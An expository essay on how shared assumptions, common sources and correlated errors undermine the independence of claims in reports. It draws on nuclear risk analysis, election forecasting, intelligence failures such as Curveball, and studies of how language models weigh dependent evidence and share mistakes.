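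In a written report, β corresponds to the share of a claim's possible errors that would make other claims false too. An author could label two claims 90% and add only one more number, by saying that about half the doubt about each comes from the same assumption. Under the formula, the chance that both are false is then about 5%, compared with 1% if the claims were independent.

The beta-factor model is crude when a group has more than two members, because it assumes that a common cause disables every member. Ma and colleagues instead use the alpha-factor model, which counts how many failure events disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The same count can be made for false claims in the memo. Among versions with at least one false claim, exactly one is false in 59% under independence and 57% with the shared forecast, so someone who checked only how often errors occur alone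 would see almost no difference. But five or more are false in 0.25% of these versions under independence and in 38% with the shared forecast.

Engineers have to decide which components to group together before they estimate anything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* lists what to compare: design or manufacturer, maintenance, environment and service conditions. Components that look different can still share a weakness. In 1998, pumps with electric motors and pumps with steam turbines failed together at one plant because the packing in both kinds failed. Similarly, a claim about pipes and a claim about loans can look unrelated but rest on the same assumption.

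An author can also count the same link several times. The NRC staff found that the risk model for one plant sorted five diesel generators into seven overlapping groups, and recommended a single group for each reactor. An author would make the same mistake if she listed "population growth" and "demand for new homes" as two assumptions and lowered her confidence for each.

According to the NRC, when inspectors find a fault in one component, analysts also raise the estimated chance of common-cause failure for the rest of its group. In the example with β at 0.1, the failure of one pump raises the other's chance of failure from 0.1% to about 10%. The cause of the first failure also matters. Ma and colleagues estimate that when the cause is environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature, both pumps fail in 3.47% of events, about three times the overall share. They still prefer estimates based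 on component type, because the recorded causes often don't match the fault under review and the data for each cause mix dissimilar equipment.

The town engineer who finds claim 9 false should likewise ask why. Her confidence in the other claims should drop from 90% to 32% only while she doesn't know the cause. If she learns that the town is growing slowly, it should drop further, to 18%. If she learns that the author misread a map of the northern district, it should return to 90%, because she has learned nothing about growth.

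Data on how often failures share a cause are scarce. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year at US plants in 1997–2001 and only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but leaves less data for estimates. Comparable figures for AI-written reports would require a record of each error's cause and of every other claim that the same cause made false. Most current tests check claims one at a time, so they don't produce this record.

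### One uncertain number in several places

Components can be linked even when no physical cause connects them. If engineers estimate the failure probability of a type of valve from one set of records, and the true probability is higher than they think, it is higher for every valve of that type. This link is called the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), by George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan, describes the error of ignoring it. The analyst has one uncertain failure rate for a type of component but treats identical components as if each had a separate rate, so a high value for one can go with a low value for another, and the calculated risk is too low.

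A small example shows why. Suppose that the failure probability *p* is either 0.0001 or 0.0019, with equal odds, so that its average is 0.001. An analyst who squares the average puts the chance that two valves both fail at one in a million. But both valves have the same *p*, whichever it is, so the right answer is the average of *p*²:

(0.0001² + 0.0019²) / 2 = 0.00000181

This is 81% higher. The general rule is

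E[*p*²] = E[*p*]² + Var(*p*)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how widely *p* could range. The analyst who squares the average leaves out the variance.

The omission can be large. Engineers often describe an uncertain failure rate with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, and express its width as an *error factor*, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. For two valves, the correct figure is e^(σ²) times the naive one, where σ is the natural logarithm of the error factor, divided by 1.645. An error factor of 3 gives a ratio of 1.6. An error factor of 10 gives σ = 1.40 and a ratio of about 7, which rises to about 360 with three valves.

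*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) applies the rule to data from Apostolakis and Kaplan's paper. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each combination of failures would damage a reactor. In the example, a system fails if two valves both fail to open. An analyst who ignores the correlation underestimates the average failure probability by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a factor of about 50, so the estimate looks far more certain than it should.

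Their document, which engineers know as NUREG-1855, is guidance on how to meet an industry standard. Analysts must determine whether the correlation matters in the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk, and include it if it does. For the most demanding grade of analysis, they include it regardless. Drouin and colleagues note that this is often less work than showing that it is negligible. The procedure is as follows:

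1. Find the failure probabilities that come from the same data and put them in one group.
2. Draw one value at random from the group's range of uncertainty, and use it for every component in the group.
3. Calculate the risk to the whole plant with that value.
4. Repeat with new draws until further repetition hardly changes the average.

Groups that rest on the same assumption differ from common-cause groups. For example, all valves of one type may share an uncertain failure rate, but only the two in the same room can be flooded together. Drouin and colleagues therefore tell analysts to model both kinds of link, since modeling one doesn't account for the other.

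The same procedure works for the memo with almost no changes. Its author could pick a 2040 population from the range that forecasters consider possible, judge all ten claims at that population, and repeat with other values. The share of rounds in which a given set of claims holds estimates their joint probability, so the author never has to guess how the claims correlate. She must not assume fast growth when judging the loan and slow growth when judging the pipe in the same round.

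When one AI system assigns confidence labels to several unrelated claims, the claims are not independent for a reader who is unsure how well calibrated the system is. Suppose it labels ten such claims 90%, and the reader thinks it equally likely that 99% or 81% of its "90%" claims are true. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all ten claims are true is (0.99¹⁰ + 0.81¹⁰) / 2, or 51%, compared with 35% if the 90% were certain. The chance that five or more are false rises from 0.16% to 1.3%.

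A risk assessment can contain so many combinations of failures that analysts discard those below a cut-off, for example one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues point out that analysts who ignore correlation when they calculate the frequencies may discard combinations that belong above the cut-off. An author can make the same mistake in prose. If she labels each of the town's two sources of money 90% likely, she may leave out what happens if both fail, because the risk of that seems to be 1%. It is almost 7%, because both claims rest on the same forecast.

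### Partly linked failures

An earthquake shakes every part of a plant at once, so analysts can't safely assume that parts fail independently. But two pumps on different floors don't shake identically, and one may have a stronger mounting. In *Correlation of Seismic Performance in Similar SSCs (Structures, Systems, and Components)*, Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues (2017) report that analysts usually avoided this difficulty by assuming one of two extremes. For identical equipment standing side by side, they assumed that if one item failed, all would fail. For everything else, they assumed full independence. Budnitz, Hardy and colleagues consider neither assumption satisfactory, because one sometimes overstates the risk and the other sometimes understates it. *The tail-oriented multi-normal model method for partially correlated seismic fragilities* (2025) describes both assumptions as still common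 practice.

The method that Budnitz and colleagues recommend splits the uncertainty about each component's strength into a common part and a part of its own. *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) illustrates it with two identical water tanks. The uncertainty about each tank's typical strength, measured as a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, is 0.30. The analysts attribute a standard deviation of 0.15 to things the tanks share, such as their material and the way engineers calculated their strength. Because variances add, each tank's own part is √(0.30² − 0.15²) = 0.26. A computer draws a separate value for each tank's own part and multiplies both by a single draw for the common part. The analysts treat the randomness of the shaking in a similar way, then calculate how often both tanks fail at each strength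 of earthquake.

The results matter most for groups that fail if any one member fails. If the members' failures are fully dependent, the group is as strong as its weakest member. In one pair of electrical cabinets, the weaker had an even chance of surviving shaking of 1.22 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. When Korlapati and colleagues allowed for partial correlation, the figure for the pair was 1.13 *g*. For two parts of a steam generator's supports, the individual figures were 1.36 and 1.35 *g*, and the combined figure was 1.23 *g*. Assuming full dependence had overstated the equipment's safety, most of all for parts of similar strength.

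A reader who has just learned about the population forecast can easily make the mistake of treating the claims as fully dependent on it. There is also a small separate doubt about each claim, and together these doubts lower the chance that all ten are true from 90% to 74%. If the recommendation needs every claim to be true, the author should name the shared assumption, give its probability, and estimate how likely each claim is to fail even if the assumption holds.

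### The 2016 election forecasts

Before Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election with 306 electoral votes, several forecasters used much the same polls but published very different odds. On election day, Quanta Magazine's *Why Nate Silver and Sam Wang Are Wrong* (2016) reported that the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a more than 99% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight had her in the low 70s. FiveThirtyEight's polls-based forecast gave Trump 28.6%, according to *Epic Fail?* in the statistics magazine Chance. The political scientist Drew Linzer gave him about 12%, as he recounts in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016).

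A US presidential candidate needs a majority of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its votes to the candidate who wins it. A forecast therefore combines many uncertain claims such as "Clinton will win Michigan". Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning each of three states and needs only one of them. If the polling errors are independent, she has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of losing all three. If the polls err in the same direction and by the same amount everywhere, that chance is 20%.

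Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton forecast, later compared his model with FiveThirtyEight's on the Princeton Election Consortium website. The two models had very similar margins between the candidates, but he had put the polling error common to all states at less than one percentage point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. The shared error had seemed to him "a minor parameter at the time". As a simplified example of how much it could matter, suppose that a candidate leads by 2.5 points in the states that will decide the election, and that the only uncertainty is one error shared by all their polls, which follows a bell curve. She has a 99.4% chance of winning if the standard deviation is one point, and a 73% chance if it is four. The inputs are invented, but the resulting probabilities are close to the two published forecasts.

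FiveThirtyEight simulated national polling errors and errors shared by a region or demographic group. In one simulation, Clinton might do worse than her polls across the whole Midwest. Its forecasters explained that her lead in the electoral vote was fragile mostly because she was polling weakly in those states and their results were highly correlated. Quartz's *The polls didn't fail we just chose to ignore the math* also blamed the most optimistic forecasts on not allowing for errors in many states at once.

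Linzer wrote on Votamatic that FiveThirtyEight's forecasters trusted the polls less, not that they read them as more favourable to Trump. This widened the range of possible results in both directions and pulled Clinton's chance toward 50%. His explanation partly agrees with Wang's, since assuming a larger common error is one way of trusting polls less. But by Linzer's account, correlation between states doesn't explain the whole gap, because forecasters also disagreed about how large polling errors might be.

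After the vote, Quanta Magazine (2016) published an illustration based on an imaginary state where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. One simple model gave her 70% and another 99%. If the polls all overstated her support, the figures changed as follows:

| Common polling error | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 99% |
| 1 point | 65% | 95% |
| 2 points | 59% | 84% |
| 3 points | 53% | 63% |
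| 4 points | 47% | 37% |

The table describes a known error against Clinton. If the direction of the error were uncertain, it could not push a leading candidate's chance of winning below 50%. The table shows how much more the confident forecast depended on the assumption that the polls had no common error.

One election can't show that a forecaster is calibrated, and something with a 12% chance happens about one time in eight. Still, Trump's victory favours the model that gave him 28.6% over the one that gave him less than 1% by more than 28 to 1. Wang concluded that it would be better to avoid probabilities and say plainly when a race is within two points. Readers would then know how large a shared error would reverse the prediction. A report can do the same for any number that several of its claims depend on. The memo's author could state the population below which the town should not build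 the plant, and each council member could then judge how likely the population is to be that low.

### Stating an assumption and what follows from it

US intelligence analysts use a routine called the *key assumptions check* to find such premises. The US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of analytic methods, describes it in four steps. The analysts write down their current conclusion. They list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. They challenge each one, asking why it must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they keep only the premises the conclusion depends on, and consider what events or information would undermine them.

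The manual uses the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington as an example. Police and the public soon believed that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. The killers were two Black men, one of them an army veteran, in a blue car. The belief about the van was worth checking because it influenced which vehicles officers stopped and what witnesses reported, so a single wrong premise could spoil many separate pieces of police work. A US Senate committee later criticized the analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons for a similar failure to question a premise.

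The routine starts from one conclusion and works back to its premises. For a report with many claims, the analysts also have to record which premises recur, as in the table for the memo. A premise that looks minor for each claim on its own may be the main risk to the whole report.

There is less evidence that the check improves judgments than its wide use suggests. Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that agencies had adopted structured analytic techniques with little testing, and that a technique meant to correct one bias can push analysts too far the other way. For example, an analyst who challenges her assumptions may end up doubting good ones. Whether or not the check improves the analysts' own judgment, it produces a written list of assumptions that other people can dispute.

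Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, requires analysts to distinguish their assumptions from both the underlying information and their judgments. It defines assumptions as suppositions used to frame or support an argument. Analysts must state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information. They must also explain how their judgments would be affected if it proved wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change those judgments.

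The same directive also sets standard phrases for probability ("likely", for example, means 55% to 80%), so it asks for both probability labels and stated assumptions. But it doesn't require a probability for the assumption itself. Without one, a reader knows what would happen if the assumption failed but not how likely it is to fail.

The memo could meet the directive's requirements and fill that gap in a few sentences, which would be more useful to the council than a second decimal place on every label. It could read, "All ten claims assume that the town will grow to 60,000 people by 2040. There is about a 10% chance that it will fall well short. In that case most of the claims are probably false and the town should not build the plant. Two years of falling applications for building permits would be an early sign."

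### Which assumptions to state

One objection to stating assumptions is that there are too many to list. The memo's claims also depend on the town still existing in 2040, the meters at the existing plant working, and households still needing water. If an author listed everything, readers could easily miss the population forecast among the trivial assumptions, and an AI system can generate a hundred such caveats with almost no effort.

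Nuclear analysts face the same difficulty because a risk assessment contains many modelling choices. Ferrante (2026), in *Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making*, says that the main purpose of treating uncertainty is to identify its important sources and deal with them. Drouin and colleagues describe how to narrow the list of assumptions. Analysts first drop those that don't bear on the decision. For example, to decide how long a plant may operate while a diesel generator is out for repair, they may need only the assumptions about accidents in which the plant loses outside power. They then work out which parts of the calculation each remaining assumption affects and whether it makes the result too cautious. Excess caution can do harm because an exaggerated risk in one place can mask a real one elsewhere.

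Next they set aside assumptions that rest on a *consensus model*, one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. They replace each remaining assumption with a credible alternative and recalculate. An assumption is *key* if the change could push the risk past the limit regulators accept, or otherwise influence the decision.

The exemption for consensus models is the weakest step. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus model still has uncertainty, which analysts should include in its numerical inputs. But nobody is likely to test a premise that a whole profession accepts, and a false one affects every report in the field. An author can reasonably leave out the consensus that water flows downhill, but a standard formula for population growth is worth mentioning even if every planning office uses it.

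An author who can't rerun a computer model can roughly estimate how many errors an assumption accounts for by multiplying the chance that it fails by the number of additional claims that would then be false. The population forecast has a 10% chance of failing and would make eight more claims false, so it accounts for 0.8 false claims, or four-fifths of the errors expected in the memo. If the neighbouring town has a 5% chance of cutting its price, which would falsify only claim 10, the assumption that it won't accounts for 0.05. A collapse of the town's government might falsify all ten claims, but its probability is one in 10,000, so it accounts for 0.001. The forecast belongs at the top of the memo, the price assumption can stay with claim 10, and the collapse needs no mention.

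This ranking only reflects how many errors each assumption could cause, so the author should also check whether its failure would reverse her advice. Interest rates affect only three of the memo's claims, but a large rise could make the loan unaffordable. She would probably state three assumptions, on population, household water use and interest rates. She should also test them in combination, because slightly slower population growth and slightly lower household water use might together defeat the case for the plant even if neither would alone.

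None of these filters can detect an assumption that isn't on the list. Someone who didn't write the report is more likely to notice it, unless they make the same assumption. A second AI system with similar training may well make it too, so its agreement would be weak evidence that nothing is missing.

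## Claims that rest on the same source

The council can compare the memo's population forecast with forecasts in other documents. Suppose the AI system searches again and finds five that give a population of 60,000 for 2040: a forecast by the regional planning office, a newspaper article, a consultant's housing study, a bank's note on the town's bonds and an encyclopedia entry. The memo could cite all five for its most important number, but if the figure in the other four came from the planning office, the five citations give the council no more evidence than the planning office's forecast alone.

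Copying is the simplest way for claims to end up resting on the same source. A summary can also repeat a figure without naming who produced it. Two demographers may do separate calculations from the same census, so an undercount affects both. Similarly, climate models that share code can share errors. If one language model wrote several web pages, they can repeat its mistake in different words, and a model that reads several sound documents may misread them all in the same way. Sometimes the later document does add evidence, for example if a consultant checked a figure against building permits before using it. Readers therefore need to know how much evidence each extra source adds, which is often some, but less than an independent source would add.

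### What ten sources are worth

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked this out for numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose that *n* sources estimate the same number, that their errors follow a bell curve with variance σ², and that the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

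Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *k* independent sources has variance σ²/*k*. The two are equal when

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

so *n* correlated sources are worth *k* independent ones. (The same expression gave the number of independent claims that the memo's ten are worth to someone testing its calibration.) Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or 1.8. As *n* grows, *k* approaches 1/*r*, so at that correlation no number of sources is worth more than two.

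| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because averaging cancels the errors that differ between reports but not the error they share. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives the same formula by splitting each report's error into a mistake in the underlying source and a mistake in reading it. The correlation *r* is then the share of the total error variance that comes from the source. If a hundred people read the same census table, averaging their reports will cancel out their misreadings but leave any error in the census itself.

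Suppose ten forecasts of the town's population each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 5,000 people. If their errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of about 1,600. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 3,700, and ninety more similar forecasts would only reduce it to about 3,550. Combining the original ten with a single forecast whose errors are independent of theirs could reduce it to about 3,000. An agent with a limited budget should therefore look for one source of a different kind before it collects more of the same.

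Nobody can read *r* off a list of citations. The formula also assumes that all pairs of sources are equally correlated, which is false when four sources are copies and the fifth is a separate study. The formula is more useful as a warning about long lists of sources than as a way to calculate exactly how much to discount them.

### Curveball

US intelligence agencies badly miscounted their sources before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 they assessed with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. They said their finding that it had mobile factories for making these weapons came from "multiple sensitive sources". The presidential commission that investigated the failure (the WMD Commission) described the actual sourcing in *Case Study: Iraq*, the first chapter of its 2005 report.

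Nearly all the information on the mobile factories came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Department, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people supplied one report each. One recanted in October 2003. The Defense Department issued a notice in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Investigators found no evidence of mobile factories after the invasion, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared Curveball's reporting fabricated.

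A December 2000 assessment still attributed the claim to "a single source", with a warning that analysts could not confirm it. The warning was gone by 2002. That autumn, a foreign official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed that other reporting supported the agencies' judgment. The commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily briefing, where a steady run of reports on one topic seemed to confirm one another even when all came from the same source.

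Analysts looked for corroboration and counted it in Curveball's favour that his accounts were detailed, that engineers thought the design would work, and that buildings stood where he had placed them. A CIA officer objected in December 2002 that the buildings' locations showed only that he had been to the site, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public material. She was right, because a liar who had visited the site could have given the same descriptions. Evidence does not count as a second source if it would look the same whether or not the first source was truthful.

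A correct count would have shown policymakers that the finding depended on Curveball, whom American intelligence could not freely question, though it would not have exposed his lie. The commission also blamed the Defense Department for failing to vet him, and analysts for explaining away satellite images that contradicted him. A record of which statements rest on which source also makes it possible to withdraw them together. If the engineer's survey of the town's pipes is faulty, the memo's author needs to find both claims 2 and 9.

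### How people judge repeated evidence

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people correct for a shared source when they have all the information they need. Participants estimated an unknown number, and four computers (A to D) each produced a noisy estimate of it. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because doubling an average and subtracting A's estimate gives the other computer's estimate.

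Suppose that A's estimate is 800 and the others are all 400. The second group sees 800, 600, 600 and 600. Someone who simply averages these gets 650, although the original estimates average 500, because she has given A five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. Many participants made this mistake, but they varied widely. Some corrected for the overlap almost completely and others hardly at all. Most could do the arithmetic but didn't notice the overlap or think it through. Drawing their attention to the original estimates improved their answers considerably.

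*The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, used material closer to a cited report. In four experiments, participants read sets of articles, most of which agreed on a question such as Japan's economic prospects. The agreeing articles relied on different primary sources for some participants and on the same one for others. Both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just stated that agreement between independent sources is more believable.

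Some of this apparent error may be reasonable doubt. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes argued in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022) that participants could not be sure the "different" sources were really independent, since two economists might use the same government statistics. When the researchers made it clear that the data were independent, participants trusted separate sources more than repetition of one. This suggests that readers of reports will use information about where claims come from if it is clear. But the tasks were short, and Enke and Zimmermann found that complexity was a large part of the problem. A council member reading a twenty-page memo has to keep track of much more than four numbers.

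### Identical reports, different evidence

A program could try to spot copies by comparing texts, but Bara proves that no method that sees only the reports can be right in every case. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and two reports support it, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the statement has a 70% chance of being true. If the reports are independent, the chance is

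0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

The reports are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule that sees only the reports must give the same answer to both. The best compromise is about 77%, which is 7 percentage points too high for copies and 7 points too low for independent reports. For reports that are right with probability *p*, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²])

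The rule needs to include where the second report came from. Better estimates of the reports' accuracy wouldn't help, because the rule already uses their true accuracy.

Similar wording can still be a clue that reports share a source, since two people rarely write the same long sentence independently, but it can also mislead. Bara had a program sort reports into groups by the similarity of their explanations. Putting the same explanations into more varied wording raised the number of groups it found by 1.4 on average. Quadrupling the number of documents behind the reports changed that number by only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The wording was deliberately artificial, so the effect of wording might be smaller in ordinary documents. But a research agent that summarises every page in its own style removes much of any clue the original wording gave.

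A report therefore has to trace each important figure to its origin, not just to the page where the agent found it. For the population forecast, the memo could cite the planning office and add that the other four documents repeat its figure. Even careful tracing can miss a dependence, because two datasets with no common origin may sample the same unrepresentative group of people, and someone who benefits from appearing independent can hide a source. Tracing two reports to the same origin also doesn't show how strongly their errors are correlated.

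Bara measured that correlation in a test with a small Claude model. The model read short invented memos about a company and inferred the company's revenue, which each memo implied but did not state. A formula then combined the answers into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the formula treated repeated readings of one memo as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94% of the time after one reading but only 26% after 32. With 16 readings of 16 separately sourced memos, the figure was 93%, so the drop came from reusing one memo, not from the number of readings.

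Accounting for which readings shared a memo raised the formula's success rate to between 85% and 94%. The rate still fell short because the model tended to repeat its own misreadings. Bara put the correlation between these misreadings at 0.72, and accounting for that as well raised the rate to between 94% and 95%. Together, the shared memo and the repeated misreadings give any two answers a correlation of about 0.81. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, 32 readings then carry about as much information as 1.2 independent reports.

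### Telling a model to count each source once

AI systems that combine reports are often instructed to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested how this instruction affects the systems' answers. They generated 2,976 cases, each with an unknown yes-or-no answer and three reports from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. Within a source, the correlation between one report being right and another being right was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, the three reports shared a source label but erred independently, like separate measurements by three employees of one office, and at 1 they were always identical.

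The prompt gave all of these numbers, along with the probability of "yes" before any reports came in, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly. For example, if "yes" starts at 50% and all six reports favour it, the results are:

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct probability of "yes" | Probability if each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
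| 0 | 3.0 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 78% | 78% |

(Clemen and Winkler's formula gives 3, 1.9, 1.4 and 1 for the second column. The middle values differ slightly because these reports are yes-or-no answers and not numerical estimates.)

Counting each source once is correct only when its reports are copies. Otherwise it discards evidence, and it discards the most when the reports are independent. Shao and colleagues measured error as the average squared distance from the correct probability. A model that perfectly follows the instruction to count each source once has an error of 0.044 when the correlation between reports is 0, which corresponds to being off by about 21 percentage points. The error falls to 0.023, 0.012 and 0 at the three higher correlations.

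Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it perfectly, which raised their error from nearly zero to 0.044 when the reports were independent and made no difference when the reports were copies.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement, treating three identical reports from one source as worth 2.9 independent ones. The instruction therefore reduced its error on copies from 0.031 to 0.001, but it raised the error on independent reports from 0.014 to 0.043. The instruction began to help somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

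GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem. It often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. When the reports were independent, it gave the answer the instruction called for in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those that answer was the same as the starting probability. Its error still fell from 0.079 to 0.065 with the instruction. Across all cases, it repeated the starting probability 43% of the time with the instruction and 53% without it, so the instruction seems to have helped mainly by getting it to use some of the evidence.

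In all four models, the instruction helped where the model had been handling the evidence worse than the rule does, and did harm where the model had been handling it better. Whether a model follows the instruction is a poor guide to whether the instruction is useful. Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining that copies add nothing but different reports from one source might. It did practically no harm but usually helped little. Arranging the reports under source headings made almost no difference on average. If a system must count each source once, it should use the majority view among that source's reports instead of the earliest report, which cuts the error from 0.045 to 0.019 when the reports are independent.

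Real documents don't state the correlations between their claims. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers describing the dependence with a verbal description. Opus and Sol had both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases with the numbers, but with the description they matched it in only 319 and 435 cases, respectively. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the exact answer depended on the missing numbers. But an agent reading ordinary web pages has even less information about the dependence than the models had here.

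### Noticing a shared source and allowing for it

Models also differ in how much they use information about where reports come from when nobody tells them how to use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports and measured how often a change in the evidence changed the model's choice. Qwen3.5-27B showed a sensible pattern. Repeating a report shifted its choices by 2 percentage points, having a second speaker relay the same observation shifted them by 6, and replacing the shared observation with a separate one shifted them by 59. The last figure was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. But when the evidence was arranged differently, the independence of the reports shifted Sol's choices by less than 1 point. A model that allows for a shared source in one document may fail to do so in another.

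Several models could identify the source with the better track record at least 99% of the time but hardly changed their choices when the researchers swapped the track records. Asking a model whether it has noticed a shared source is therefore a weak check on whether it has allowed for that source in its answer. Organising the same facts by source and evidence, instead of stating them in prose, helped somewhat. It increased the influence of separate origins by 9 to 11 points in two of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested this way.

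Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve models revise an answer when a message proposes another one. The models largely ignored an exact repeat of a message, as they should. But a second, distinct message that agreed with the first had only roughly 40% to 70% of the first message's effect, whereas two independent sources should each count in full. These models were therefore more likely to undervalue real corroboration than to be swayed by simple repetition.

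In more than ten million trials, a wrong answer was more persuasive when the model had considered it likely beforehand. If a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, a model that tends to make that error is more likely to accept 137 than to notice that the answer is 127. A second model is therefore a poor checker of the first if both tend to make the same mistakes. Models can also use solutions that they would reject if asked to check them. On logic puzzles, eleven of twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions they were asked to judge, but all twelve adopted such solutions at least 93% of the time when given one and asked to solve the puzzle.

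### Different models, the same mistakes

Different models make the same mistakes often enough that their agreement is much less informative than it looks, though the rate varies with the test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting couldn't reveal which.

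Numerical estimates show the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on rough estimation questions. The correlation was about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. At that level, 15 models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because when an event that deserved a 10% chance happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. This applies to people too, so the gap between models and people is more informative than the 0.77 alone, although the human range comes from other research.

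Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors. Among the small models in the estimation test, those from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than the rest.

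Still, some pairs of models share few errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on difficult science questions. Of the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% for one pair and 2.1% for another. An author who wants an independent check would have to measure this overlap, because company names don't reveal it and confidence labels may not either. In a small sample for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude were both highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

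Hard questions alone could make models fail together, so *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each pair of models should do so given the difficulty of each question. Across 18 models from six families, joint failures were more common than difficulty explained. The more dependent two models were, the more one tended to approve the other's wrong answers when judging them (a correlation of about 0.5). Giving less weight to judges that shared errors with one another or with the model they judged made the verdicts 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote.

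Discounting similar models can also backfire, like the instruction to count each source once. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) combined the answers of 13 agents built on five base models, giving each group of agents that shared a base model or usually agreed about one vote in total. On 10,000 general-knowledge questions, this method was 70.7% accurate, compared with 67.4% for a majority vote. It worked because the largest group of similar agents was the least accurate. In tests on 2,852 smaller combinations of agents, discounting helped when the largest group was less accurate than the others and hurt when it was the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no way to tell these situations apart without knowing some of the right answers.

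Using 20 questions with known answers to pick the single most accurate agent worked better than every method of combining the agents' votes on three of the four benchmarks. The town's engineer may likewise learn more by checking a few of the memo's claims against original records than by asking ten AI systems whether they agree with it.

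## Claims inferred from earlier claims

When an author infers one claim from another, any mistake in the first carries over to the second, however careful the inference. An engineer who has time to check only a few claims therefore gains more by checking those at the start of a chain than those at the end. A confidence label on a claim late in the chain can describe either how likely the author thinks the claim is to be true or only how confident she is that it follows from the earlier claims.

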